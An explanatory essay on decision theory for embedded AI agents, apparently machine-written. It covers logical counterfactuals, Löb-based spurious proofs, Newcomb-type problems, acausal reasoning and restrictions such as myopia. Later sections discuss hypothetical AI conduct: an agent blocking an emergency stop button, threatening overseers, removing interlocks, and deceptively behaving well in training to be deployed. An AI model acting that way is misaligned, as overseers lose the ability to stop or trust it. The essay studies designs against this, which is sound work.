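# Designing agents to avoid self-prediction and acausal reasoning instead of solving logical counterfactuals

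## Why an agent's own choice is hard to evaluate, and the proposal to design around the difficulty

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options, given what it believes and wants. The usual method is to list the available actions, work out what would happen after each, and take the one with the best expected result. This treats the agent as separate from its situation, like someone playing a video game, whose button presses affect the game but whose brain is no part of it. Real agents are part of the world they act on. A program that makes decisions is a physical process. Other people can read its code or run copies of it, and the program may be able to predict what it will do.

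An agent that chooses by comparing the outcomes of its possible actions runs into a problem when it can reason about its own code. A deterministic program takes exactly one action in any given situation, so asking what would happen if it took a different one means asking about an event that its code rules out. Decision theorists have no agreed method for answering such questions. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, are trying to develop one. Others propose building agents that never face the question, for instance because they form no beliefs about their own choices.

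### The five-and-ten problem

In the simplest case, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, with no other people involved and no uncertainty about the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the obstacles facing agents that are part of their own environment, shows how a sensible-looking agent can end up taking the five.

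They write the agent and its world as two short programs. The universe program U returns 10 if the agent program A outputs 10, and 5 if A outputs 5. The agent has the source code of both. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A outputs 5 then U outputs x, and if A outputs 10 then U outputs y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10. If the search runs long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and outputs 5, even though 10 is worth more.

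The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. In symbols, this is □(□P → P) → □P, where □P means "P has a proof". The argument takes P to be the statement "if A outputs 5 then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10 then U outputs 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The agent eventually finds it. In P the five is worth 5 and the ten is worth 0, so the agent outputs 5.
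3. U therefore outputs 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent does not output 10. In standard logic an "if-then" statement with a false "if" part is true whatever comes after the "then", so "if A outputs 10 then U outputs 0" is true as well.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's proof system knows both programs and can carry out this same reasoning.
6. By Löb's theorem the system proves P. The agent finds that proof and takes the five.

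Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though it contains no mistake. P is true of this agent because the agent takes the five, and it takes the five because it has proved P.

The error comes from using an "if-then" statement to value an option. Because the agent does not take the ten, "if A outputs 10 then U outputs 0" is true, but so are "if A outputs 10 then U outputs 10" and "if A outputs 10 then U outputs 1,000,000". All of these are true simply because their antecedent is false, so they carry no information about what the ten is worth. The agent acts on whichever one its search happens to find. Experience doesn't correct the error, because the agent never takes the ten and never sees what it would have received.

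The same defect can make an option look too good. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and recommends the first option it can prove leads to the outcome being considered. They apply it to a program that always outputs "Low", in a world where "High" is worth 3, "Med" is worth 2 and "Low" is worth 1. The procedure can prove that the program never outputs "Med", and from this it can prove that outputting "Med" would be worth 3, so it may recommend "Med". The procedure avoids this error when it evaluates its own choice. If it ever proved that it would not pick some option, it would then pick that option, which is a contradiction, so a consistent system contains no such proof. Soares and Fallenstein do not find this reassuring, and they doubt that logical implication is the right way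 to evaluate options.

The difficulty remains when the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. An agent certain that it will not take the ten gives that act probability zero, and the expected value of an outcome conditional on an event of probability zero is 0/0, which is undefined. No real machine can be certain of its own behaviour, since hardware can fail, but an agent that relies on this fact evaluates the alternative by imagining that its hardware has failed. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it would have to be broken to do so, and if it always goes left for that reason, it has learned nothing about the right-hand path itself.

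In all these cases the agent lacks a *logical counterfactual*, a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation, such as the agent's own decision procedure, had a different output from the one it has. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent needs "if my procedure output 10, I would have ten dollars" to be true and "if my procedure output 10, I would have nothing" to be false, even when the procedure in fact outputs 5. Ordinary counterfactuals are easier to handle because they describe consistent worlds, such as one in which someone struck a match that in fact stayed in its box. A world in which a given program has an output other than its actual one is contradictory, and it is unclear which parts of logic to hold fixed when imagining it.

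People looking at the problem from outside can easily evaluate the agent's options by imagining a different agent in its place. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this already assumes most of the answer, because it divides the universe into an agent and everything else, with a hole where another agent could fit. They worry that *self-prediction*, in which an agent forms beliefs about its own present or future outputs, exposes a gap in our understanding of choice even when nothing else about the world is in doubt. They don't claim that future machines will get stuck choosing between two banknotes.

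### Newcomb's problem and three rules for choosing

The gap matters more when someone else predicts the agent's choice. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A *predictor*, a system that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast, has already filled the boxes and left. It is right 99% of the time, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would take only that box.

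*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best causal consequences. A common way to make this precise is to draw a graph of what causes what, remove the links from the act's causes to the act, set the act to each option in turn, and trace the effects. The agent's choice does not affect what is already in the boxes. If the opaque box is full with probability p, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a CDT agent takes both and typically leaves with $1,000.

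An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* (EDT) chooses the act with the best expected outcome, given that it takes that act. Given that the agent takes only the opaque box, the box has a 99% chance of being full, and the expected payoff is $990,000. Given that it takes both boxes, the chance is 1% and the expected payoff is $11,000, so an EDT agent takes only the opaque box.

*Logical decision theory* (LDT) is a family of rules, including functional and updateless decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which show the same answer to the same sum though neither affects the other. An LDT agent treats its choice between one box and two as the result of a calculation that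 the predictor has also done, and it takes one box.

EDT and LDT agree here, but they differ in the smoking lesion problem, which is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless. A hidden lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and survival is worth $1,000,000. An agent following the textbook version of EDT refrains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, and so does an LDT agent, since a lesion contains no copy or model of anyone's decision procedure. However, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge versions of EDT that smoke, and Abram Demski argues that EDT and CDT agree in this case in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a published conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research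 Institute (MIRI) and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

There is no consensus on Newcomb's problem. Defenders of CDT hold that taking both boxes is rational and that the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards people for what they choose, however they reach that choice, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box.

The three rules also depend to different degrees on the missing theory. CDT needs only a causal graph with the agent's act marked on it, though Soares and Fallenstein note that drawing one is not trivial when the "act" is the behaviour of a great many transistors. EDT needs conditional probabilities, so it runs into the 0/0 problem. LDT needs logical counterfactuals themselves, because to compare taking one box with taking two, the agent has to know what else would be different if its procedure had the other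 output.

### Acausal reasoning

The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor in Newcomb's problem, which can look contrived, with a copy of the agent. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, two agents who reason identically sit in separate rooms and each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing.

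A CDT agent reasons that its choice has no effect on the other room and that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever happens there. Its twin reasons the same way, so both defect and leave with $1,000 each. EDT and LDT agents cooperate and leave with $1 million each. The EDT agent cooperates because doing so is good evidence that its twin cooperates. The LDT agent reasons that the same procedure is running in both rooms, so both will do whatever that procedure outputs.

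This is *acausal reasoning*, in which an agent chooses partly for the sake of outcomes that its choice is correlated with or logically linked to but does not cause, such as the choices of copies, predictors or simulators. The agent cooperates because of what its twin will do, even though it knows that it cannot influence the twin, since no signal passes between the rooms.

The link between the two choices needn't be perfect. If the other player matches the agent's choice only 90% of the time, an agent that takes the correlation into account expects $900,000 from cooperating and $101,000 from defecting. Soares and Fallenstein use the same 90% figure for a more practical case, in which an AI system plays such a game against its own programmers, who know its design and can forecast its behaviour fairly well. It is hard to say how far the reasoning extends beyond clean cases like these. In the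 exchange with MIRI, Nick Beckstead asked how one would estimate how many extra votes one's favoured candidate gets when one decides to vote, beyond the standard answer of one. Demski proposed asking how strongly one's decision correlates with other people's while disregarding some of what one knows, an adjustment he called ad hoc.

Demski and Garrabrant raise the further complication that a predictor may announce its forecast to the agent. If the agent always does the opposite of what it hears, no forecast it hears can be accurate. If the agent would fulfil any of several forecasts on hearing it, the predictor can steer the agent by choosing which one to announce.

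### The same difficulty for systems that only answer questions

An *oracle*, an AI whose only action is to answer questions, can face the same difficulty. Its answer is also an output, and when people act on it, whether the answer is true can depend on which answer the oracle gives.

Suppose a widely trusted oracle publishes the probability that depositors will run on a certain bank this month. If the forecast is below 50%, most of them leave their money where it is, and the chance of a run is 10%. If the forecast is 50% or higher, enough of them withdraw that the chance is 90%. Levmore (2026) observes in *Capital Markets and Oracles* that even someone who understands self-fulfilling forecasts has reason to act on one, because others will trust the forecaster.

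If the oracle announces a 0.1 chance of a run, the chance is 0.1, and if it announces 0.9, the chance is 0.9. Each of these is a *fixed point*, a prediction that is accurate once the oracle announces it. Both are also calibrated, because over many such banks, runs would follow a tenth of the 0.1 forecasts and nine tenths of the 0.9 forecasts.

Scoring the oracle on accuracy doesn't determine which forecast it will announce. The Brier score, a standard measure, penalises a forecast by the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. Announcing 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, and announcing 0.9 has the same expected loss, 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Any other forecast does worse (0.3, for example, has an expected loss of 0.13), so training for accuracy would push the oracle towards one of these two numbers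 but give it no reason to prefer either. The choice matters to depositors because the bank will probably survive if the oracle announces 0.1 and probably fail if it announces 0.9.

The tie is exact only because the numbers are symmetric, but asymmetric numbers don't solve the problem. If a high forecast made a run 95% likely, announcing 0.95 would have an expected loss of only 0.0475, so an oracle that minimised its loss would announce the run.

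Social scientists have long known about this. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the discussion from Robert Merton's 1948 work on self-fulfilling prophecy to two 1954 papers, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and one by Herbert Simon. These papers used a fixed-point theorem to show that a correct public prediction can exist if people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast. Without continuity, a correct prediction may not exist. If a forecast of 50% or more brought in a regulator who cut the chance of a run to 10%, while a lower forecast left everyone complacent and the chance at 90%, every possible announcement would be wrong. Heitzig thinks the more common problem is having too many fixed points. In his example, a forecast that a startup has a 10% chance of success would be correct if announced, and so would a forecast of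 90%. The oracle's choice between them affects the founder's future, but her question gives no basis for making it.

A good score also doesn't guarantee a fixed point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for any strictly proper scoring rule (one under which honesty is the best policy when forecasts have no effects), there are situations where the best-scoring forecast is not a fixed point, even though exactly one exists. For example, suppose an oracle is graded by the Brier score, and the chance of an event is 0.05 plus 0.9 times the probability the oracle announces. The only fixed point is 0.5, which has an expected loss of 0.25, the worst of any forecast. Announcing a probability of 1 raises the chance to 0.95 and lowers the expected loss to 0.05.

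The oracle is in much the same position as the agent facing two banknotes. To answer well, it needs to know what would follow from each answer it might give, including the ones it won't. If it relies on a prediction of its own answer instead, its reasoning can become circular. It might expect to announce 0.9, conclude from this that a run is 90% likely, and therefore announce 0.9. The forecast then comes true, as the spurious proof did, so the oracle's record contains no error to correct.

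### Solving the problem or avoiding it

One response is to find a correct account of logical counterfactuals and build agents that use it. Soares and Fallenstein argue that without a formal definition of a good decision, nobody can justify much confidence in the practical shortcuts a powerful system would use to make decisions. They examine two ways of formalising updateless decision theory, one based on graphs with both logical and causal links and one based on proof search, and find neither satisfactory. Work in this direction continues, and some of it uses self-prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they expect to observe. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, which makes it similar to an EDT agent,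 and it can justify cooperating with its twin.

The other response is to avoid the problem with a *restriction*, a design feature meant to keep the agent from predicting itself or reasoning acausally. In an early example, a commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* notes that a proposed fix blocks the spurious proof because the agent's proof system does not have the agent's source code among its axioms. In the exchange with Open Philanthropy, Scott Garrabrant mentions, half jokingly, that one might prefer to build tools that do not identify with their own algorithm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more developed proposal, which is to train a predictor so that the effects of its answers never serve as a reward signal and it has no stake in which outcomes those answers bring about. It is disputed whether designers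 who take this route can do without the theory.

Some proposed restrictions keep an agent from predicting its own choice, by withholding its source code from its reasoning or by making its actions unpredictable to it. Others let it plan only a little way ahead or make it *myopic*, so that it cares only about reward within the current step or episode. A designer can also give the agent a choice rule that counts only causal influence, as CDT does, or a stricter variant under which the agent assumes that its act cannot influence any other decision, even its own later ones. For oracles and other predictors, designers usually try to arrange training so that the system gains nothing from the effects of its answers. The bluntest restriction is to stop an AI from thinking about some subject at all, such as distant superintelligences that might be simulating it.

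## Agents built not to predict their own choice

The most literal restriction leaves an agent with no beliefs about which act it is about to choose. Wolfgang Spohn in 1977, and later Isaac Levi, argued that people should have no such beliefs while they are making up their minds. Levi's slogan for the view was "deliberation crowds out prediction". If Spohn and Levi are right, an agent doesn't need these beliefs to choose well.

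Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. On the weak thesis, someone choosing among several options gives none of them a probability of zero or one. This is enough to rule out the certainty that causes trouble in the five-and-ten problem. On the strong thesis, she gives them no probabilities at all, so a woman deciding between two jobs has no probability, 70% or otherwise, for taking the first. Both theses apply only to the choice she is currently making. Levi allows that a person may predict her later choices, much as she predicts other people's.

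*Prediction and Decision* (2026) gives an example meant to show how different predicting an action is from deciding to do it. Neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain that lets them control your thoughts and behaviour. They tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime, and you believe them. You can now predict the walk based on evidence about what is likely. If you decided to go for a walk, you would also have a view of your future, but it would be based on your reasons for going.

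### The betting argument

Spohn and Levi both start from a common way of measuring belief. Suppose you would be equally willing to buy or sell, for $90, a ticket that pays $200 if it rains tomorrow. Your betting rate for rain is then 90/200, or 0.45, and on this view that is also your probability for rain. This way of measuring belief runs into difficulty when the ticket pays out on something you are about to do.

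Levi (2007) restates his version of the argument in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. For example, a woman might be choosing between job A, worth 10 to her, and job B, worth 6. She can also buy a ticket that pays 5 if she takes job A.

1. If she has a probability for taking job A, it equals her betting rate on taking it.
2. She decides about the job and the ticket together, so she has four options. If the ticket costs C, job A is worth 15 − C with the ticket and 10 without it. Job B is worth 6 − C with the ticket and 6 without it.
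3. At any price below 5, job A with the ticket is the best of the four, and at a price of exactly 5 nothing beats it. She will pay up to 5 for a ticket that pays 5, which is a betting rate of 1.
4. By the first step, she is certain that she will take job A.
5. By the weak thesis, an act that she is certain not to take is not among her options. So job B was never an option.
6. The same goes for every choice between a better act and a worse one. Her options always shrink to the ones that a theory of rational choice would recommend, and the theory never rules anything out.

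Levi rejects any theory of choice that never rules out an option, so he drops the assumption that the agent assigns a probability to taking job A.

In Spohn's shorter version, a bet on your own act is attractive because of its net gain, which can turn a worse act into the best one. Suppose an act needs a bonus of more than 4 to become the best one. A ticket that costs 10 and pays 15 brings a gain of 5, so you buy it and do the act. A ticket that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to prize but brings a gain of only 2, so you decline. Your willingness to bet doesn't follow that ratio, so there is no betting rate to measure.

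Rabinowicz replies to Spohn that the buyer has to be certain of doing the act once she holds the ticket. She could be certain of that if she were certain of her own rationality, but then she would also be certain which act she will take, and the weak thesis forbids that. Against Levi he argues that someone willing to take a package may not be willing to take just one part of it. For example, a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle is glad to swerve and accelerate together, but he had better not accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve.

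Levi answers that the job and the ticket form a single option under the woman's control. If she is unsure, when choosing this package, whether she will take the job, then the package is not really an option for her. And if she considers the ticket alone, as an observer would, she is predicting and no longer deliberating.

This seems a fair defence of the third step, but it leaves the first open to objection. Rabinowicz grants that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its options and concludes that probabilities are not always betting rates. An offer of 5 for taking job A gives the woman a new motive to take it, so the offer changes the probability it was supposed to measure. He describes an arrangement that would avoid this, in which she commits to a price without any idea whether she will have to buy the ticket or sell it. If she judges the commitment by its worst case, she accepts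 only the price that matches her probability. He admits that such conditions hardly ever occur.

Jim Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, also thinks that Levi measures belief in the wrong way. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) report that Joyce counts intentions as a kind of belief, so as a person comes to favor job A, she also becomes more confident that she will take it. Yet he holds that someone who is deliberating may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price conclude that his disagreement with Levi is largely about words. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* states the thesis similarly, as the view that a deliberator should not take such evidence into account. A designer can build this version fairly directly, since the agent can still make predictions about itself, which only have to be kept from influencing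 its choice.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek objects that the strong thesis opens a gap in people's beliefs every time they deliberate. In one of his examples, your probability for choosing red wine with dinner is one half in the afternoon. The thesis requires that probability to vanish at seven, when you start to deliberate, and to come back once you have decided, although you learned nothing at seven that undermined it. He also finds it odd that onlookers may have a probability for your choice while you, who have better evidence, may not.

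Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps in credence are ordinary. In their example, Miss Marple is 75% confident that the butler did it, and then she finds new evidence. While she is thinking it over, it would be misleading to report her as 75% confident, and she has no new figure yet. They treat deliberation as the same kind of updating, about what one will do oneself. They concede that a model of Marple could keep the old figure, in which case the dispute is partly about what counts as a credence.

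An agent that has no probability for its own choice must also lack probabilities for events that depend on that choice. Hájek imagines deliberating between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any probability he gives to her worrying is then also his probability of going to Iraq. The same problem arises if she worries with probability 0.9 if he goes to Iraq and 0.1 if he goes to Italy. If he puts the chance that she will worry at 0.3, his probability of going to Iraq has to be (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. So a designer who wants to hide an agent's choice from it must also hide every forecast that depends on the choice, or the agent can calculate the missing probability.

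Levi calls such probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon", though he does not claim that a deliberating agent who has them would contradict itself. Rabinowicz thinks they have some use, since a person can save time by giving little thought to options she is unlikely to take. The probabilities also help to explain why some decisions never settle. In a case known as Death in Damascus, being inclined to flee to one city is evidence that Death is waiting there, which makes another city look better, and so on.

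Neither side shows that an agent needs a probability for its present act in order to rank its options. Even EDT can do without one if the agent has conditional probabilities directly and does not compute them as ratios. An agent that plans several steps ahead does need some expectation about its later acts. Rabinowicz also considers a mind in which the part that chooses cannot access some of another part's predictions. He doubts that people need such a barrier, but an engineer can still build one into an agent.

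### Playing chicken with the universe

A program that reasons by proof cannot easily avoid forming beliefs about itself, because its search can find whatever follows from its source code. The rule known as "playing chicken with the universe" addresses this by having the agent take any action it can prove it will not take, contradicting the proof.

If the agent with the two banknotes applies this rule before doing anything else, and its proof system is consistent, it cannot prove "if A outputs 10 then U outputs 0", the statement on which the spurious proof depended. The code of U also gives "if A outputs 10 then U outputs 10". U cannot output both numbers, so a proof of the spurious statement could be extended in a few lines to a proof that A does not output 10. The agent would find that proof and, following the rule, take the ten. Its proof system could then check this run of the program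 and prove that the agent does take the ten, contradicting itself. Since a consistent system has no proof of the spurious statement, the agent relies on what the code of U plainly implies and takes the ten.

Any real proof search has a limit, so the agent must apply the rule to proofs slightly longer than the ones it will act on later. Otherwise, facts correlated with the choice can cause the problem the rule is meant to prevent. Suppose the agent always pictures the number it is about to pick, and it proves that it will picture a five. Taking the ten would then contradict something it has proved, even though it has proved nothing about the choice itself. One more inference yields "I will not take the ten", which triggers the rule again, but an agent that stops its search just before that inference is not protected.

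The chicken rule keeps the agent from proving what it will do, but someone else can still work out the choice by using a stronger proof system or running the program. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a stronger claim, that it will not always be possible to predict a free agent even with full information and no randomness in its decision procedure. An agent that did the opposite of every forecast it heard would be an example.

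The rule also depends heavily on the proof system being consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including "I will not walk off the cliff", and the rule then makes the agent walk off the cliff. Abram Demski's Troll Bridge problem shows that the possibility of inconsistency can lead the agent to reason badly even when its proof system is consistent.

In Troll Bridge, an agent can stay put for a payoff of 0 or cross a bridge for a payoff of 10. If the agent crosses and its proof system is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Assume the system is consistent, so the bridge is safe. The agent follows the chicken rule, and when the rule does not apply, it takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Let Q be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

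1. Suppose Q has a proof and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent can prove that staying is worth 0, so it has crossed for one of two reasons. Either it proved that it would not cross, and the chicken rule sent it over, or it also proved that crossing has some better payoff.
3. Two different payoffs for crossing together imply that the agent does not cross. So for either reason the system has a proof that the agent does not cross. By checking the run of the program it can also prove that the agent does, so it is inconsistent.
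4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10, as Q states.
5. The agent's proof system can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if Q has a proof, then Q is true". By Löb's theorem it proves Q.

The agent finds the proof and does not cross. The chicken rule does not help, because Q alone does not imply that the agent will not cross. To derive that conclusion, the system would have to rule out the troll's attack by proving its own consistency, which a consistent system of this kind cannot do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

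The agent gives up 10 because it treats a symptom of broken reasoning as a consequence of crossing. From the agent's perspective, crossing would be evidence that its logic had failed, but crossing does not cause the failure, just as smoking does not cause the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. The chicken rule removes one class of bad conditionals but does not specify which of the remaining ones the agent should use to value an act.

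### Acting at random now and then

Agents that learn probabilities can use a similar remedy by occasionally taking each available act at random. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* examines this remedy for logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to logical statements by running a market in which traders bet on them. Without random acts, a false belief about an untaken act can persist in such a market. For example, a rich trader might bet that the ten-dollar bill will turn out worthless, on the condition that the agent takes it. The agent relies on the market price, so it takes the five-dollar bill instead. This voids the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can place it again the next day.

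If the agent takes each act with a small probability ε, whatever it expects, it will sometimes take the ten, and the trader will have to pay. The agent eventually chooses the ten in all but about a fraction ε of its decisions. A commenter on the post asks whether it would be enough for the market to treat every act as slightly probable, without the agent ever acting at random. The reply is that the trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the ten sometimes.

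Actually taking random actions is harmful when some of them are dangerous. An agent that makes a million decisions with ε at 0.001 will take a disastrous action about a thousand times if that action is always available.

The deeper worry in the post is that the agent can now take the same act for two different reasons, and the results can differ. It can take the ten because it expects more money that way, or because its random rule came up. Suppose the agent receives the face value of the note it takes, plus $100 multiplied by the probability that a predictor gives to its taking the five. The predictor knows exactly what the agent knows, so it cannot tell when the random acts will happen. Let ε be 1%. While the agent normally takes the five, the predictor gives that a probability of 99%, and the agent gets $99 + $5 = $104. When it occasionally takes the ten at random, it gets $109. It learns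 that the ten pays better and switches. Now the predictor gives the five a probability of 1%, and the agent gets $1 + $10 = $11. Random fives pay only $6, so it has no reason to switch back.

Those observations were all accurate. Taking the ten at random earns $5 more than taking the five because it doesn't change the prediction. A policy of taking the ten does change it, and costs the agent $93 per decision. The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. Random defections don't affect what the opponent expects, so they benefit the agent, and it learns to defect. The opponent then learns to expect defection.

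Exploration has made an EDT agent ignore its correlation with the predictor, which might please a designer who wants to keep the agent out of acausal reasoning. But this result depends on the predictor being unable to foresee the agent's random acts. If it could foresee those too, taking the five at random would pay $105 and taking the ten at random only $10, so the agent would learn to take the five.

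Troll Bridge also has a version for agents that explore, in which the troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses at random. The agent's early crossings are all random and all score −10, so it never crosses on purpose, although a deliberate crossing would score 10. More exploration only adds misleading data.

### Planning in an edited copy of the world

The agent designs in Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) are built to keep self-prediction out of the agent's calculations. They use two models. The *learning world* describes the agent in its real surroundings, where it acts, observes what follows and keeps a record. A learning system uses this record to build a function L, which estimates the next state of the surroundings from the current state and the agent's action. The *planning world* starts from the current state and uses L to step forward, leaving the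 agent's actions unspecified. At each moment, the agent works out which policy earns the most reward in the planning world, then takes the action recommended by that policy in the real world.

The record also contains the agent's own past acts, so a second learning system could use it to build a model M of how the agent behaves. Holtman acknowledges this possibility, but none of his agents uses M in its planning world. Such an agent could predict itself very well and still choose as if it could not. This is close to the divided mind that Rabinowicz described. Given the two banknotes, the agent sets its act first to "take the five" and then to "take the ten", reads the values 5 and 10 from L, and takes the ten.

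Holtman avoids impossible worlds by treating a counterfactual as a second diagram, made by altering the first. In a game with a green die and a red one, he redraws the red die with a six on every face and computes the scores from the new diagram. The altered game is consistent. The planning world does not contain the agent's program, so nobody has to imagine that program producing an output other than its actual one. The method does depend on L being right about actions the agent seldom takes, so the agent may still need random exploration, which Holtman lists among the ways his designs could fail.

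The edit can also remove other machinery that affects the agent. Holtman's main example is an emergency stop button. In the learning world, the agent stops acting once someone presses the button. In the planning world, the button still exists and people may still press it, but the agent keeps acting.

Suppose a machine makes one part per hour for ten hours, and L predicts that an operator will press the button at the end of the fourth hour. The machine can start work at once, or spend the first hour blocking the button and then work.

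| Plan | Parts made in the planning world | Parts made in the real world |
|---|---|---|
| Work from the start | 10 | 4 |
| Block the button, then work | 9 | 9 |

An agent that planned with an accurate model would compare 4 with 9 and block the button. Holtman's agent compares 10 with 9, leaves the button alone, and stops when the operator presses it.

The edit works by giving the agent a false forecast. The machine expects to be working in the fifth hour but will be standing still, so it overestimates its output by six parts. The designer wants that mistake, but it affects every other plan the machine makes. If the machine lights a furnace in the third hour and plans to put it out in the sixth, the plan is safe in the planning world, but in the real world the furnace stays lit because the machine has stopped. Holtman mentions that a more advanced design could switch to a prepared shutdown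 policy instead of doing nothing. The designers would have to write that policy, because the agent's planning gives it no reason to prepare for a stop.

The edit also does not remove every reason to interfere with the button. The people in the planning world think and react like real people, so if the agent considers threatening them to make them help it, the threat may work better once they cannot reach the button. Holtman advises human overseers to watch for this. Besides the button, his design has two automatic interlocks. One stops the agent after a set running time, and the other stops it if its expected score rises above a set limit. He accepts that no such measure can provably bring the risk to zero.

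He rejects the suggestion that a sufficiently intelligent agent would figure out the arrangement and remove the interlocks to earn more reward. He argues that only the agent in the planning world has that reward function, and that the real one just carries out the policy. That seems right if engineers have actually built the system to this specification.

Even without M, the agent's past behaviour can still affect its plans through L, which is learned from a record of the agent's acts and what happened next. If a copy of the agent works nearby and responds to the same conditions, the record will often show the two acting alike, and the learning system may treat the copy's act as a result of the agent's. The agent would then cooperate with its copy much as an EDT agent does, without predicting itself.

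## Short horizons and bounded planning

An agent cooperates with a distant copy because it wants something that the copy's cooperation brings. The restrictions in the last section apply to the agent's beliefs or its planning model, but designers can also limit what the agent wants. An agent that cares only about the reward it receives in the current episode gains nothing it wants from a copy running next week, or from a simulator who promises a reward after the episode ends.

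Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger's *Open Problems in Myopia* calls an agent *time-limited myopic* if it gives no weight to later reward. Its discount factor γ, the fraction of a reward's value that remains after one step of delay, is 0. Their example is an agent that imitates a person. A far-sighted imitator might give the person a very simple plan today, because someone following it is easier to imitate tomorrow. A myopic imitator gains nothing by doing this.

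Their main concern is deception. An AI system with goals its designers did not intend might behave well during training so that they deploy it, then pursue those goals. This means giving up reward now for more later, which a myopic agent seems to have no reason to do.

Myopia doesn't change how an agent reasons about rewards within an episode. The twin prisoner's dilemma gives its reward immediately, so a myopic EDT agent still cooperates with its twin. It also still takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

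### A button that costs the next episode

Xu and Hubinger show with a simple game that a short horizon isn't enough even across episodes. In each episode the agent can press a button or refrain. Pressing adds 1 to its reward in this episode and takes 10 from its reward in the next. A patient agent refrains, so refraining is the analogue of deception. The designer therefore wants the agent to press. If the agent always presses, every episode after the first ends with a reward of −9.

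A myopic CDT agent presses. If the chance that the agent in the previous episode pressed is p, pressing is worth 1 − 10p and refraining is worth −10p. The current agent cannot affect p, so pressing is always better by 1.

A myopic EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about the previous episode. The agent in that episode ran the same program and faced the same button, so it probably made the same choice. If m is the probability that the two choices match, pressing has an expected reward of 1 − 10m, and refraining has an expected reward of −10(1 − m).

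| Chance that the previous episode chose the same way | Expected reward if the agent presses | Expected reward if it refrains |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4 | −5 |
| 55% | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| 90% | −8 | −1 |
| 100% | −9 | 0 |

Above 55%, the agent refrains. It still cares only about the current episode, but it refrains because doing so is evidence that earlier events were favorable for its reward.

The myopic EDT agent behaves as if it cared about the future, even though its designers set its discount factor γ to 0. With a 90% match, it values pressing at 7 less than refraining. An agent that cared about the next episode 80% as much as the current one would reach the same figure, because 1 − 0.8 × 10 = −7. In general, a myopic EDT agent in this game makes the same choices as a far-sighted agent with a discount factor of 2m − 1, where m is the match rate (0.9 in this example).

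Xu and Hubinger describe the same reasoning as an implicit deal in which each agent refrains if and only if its predecessor did. If the match is perfect, the deal leaves each agent 9 better off than if they all pressed. An LDT agent also refrains, for the same reason it cooperates with its twin.

The EDT agent's reasoning depends on what it knows. If it can read in a log what the agent did in the previous episode, its own choice is no longer evidence about that, and it presses. Numbering the episodes could have the same effect. The agent in episode 1 has no predecessor, so it presses. The agent in episode 2 can work this out and presses as well, and the same reasoning applies to every later episode. A designer could therefore weaken the implicit deal by giving the agent more information. This wouldn't work on an updateless agent, which follows the policy that looked best before it learned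 anything and so still refrains after seeing its predecessor refrain.

### Doubts about which agent one is

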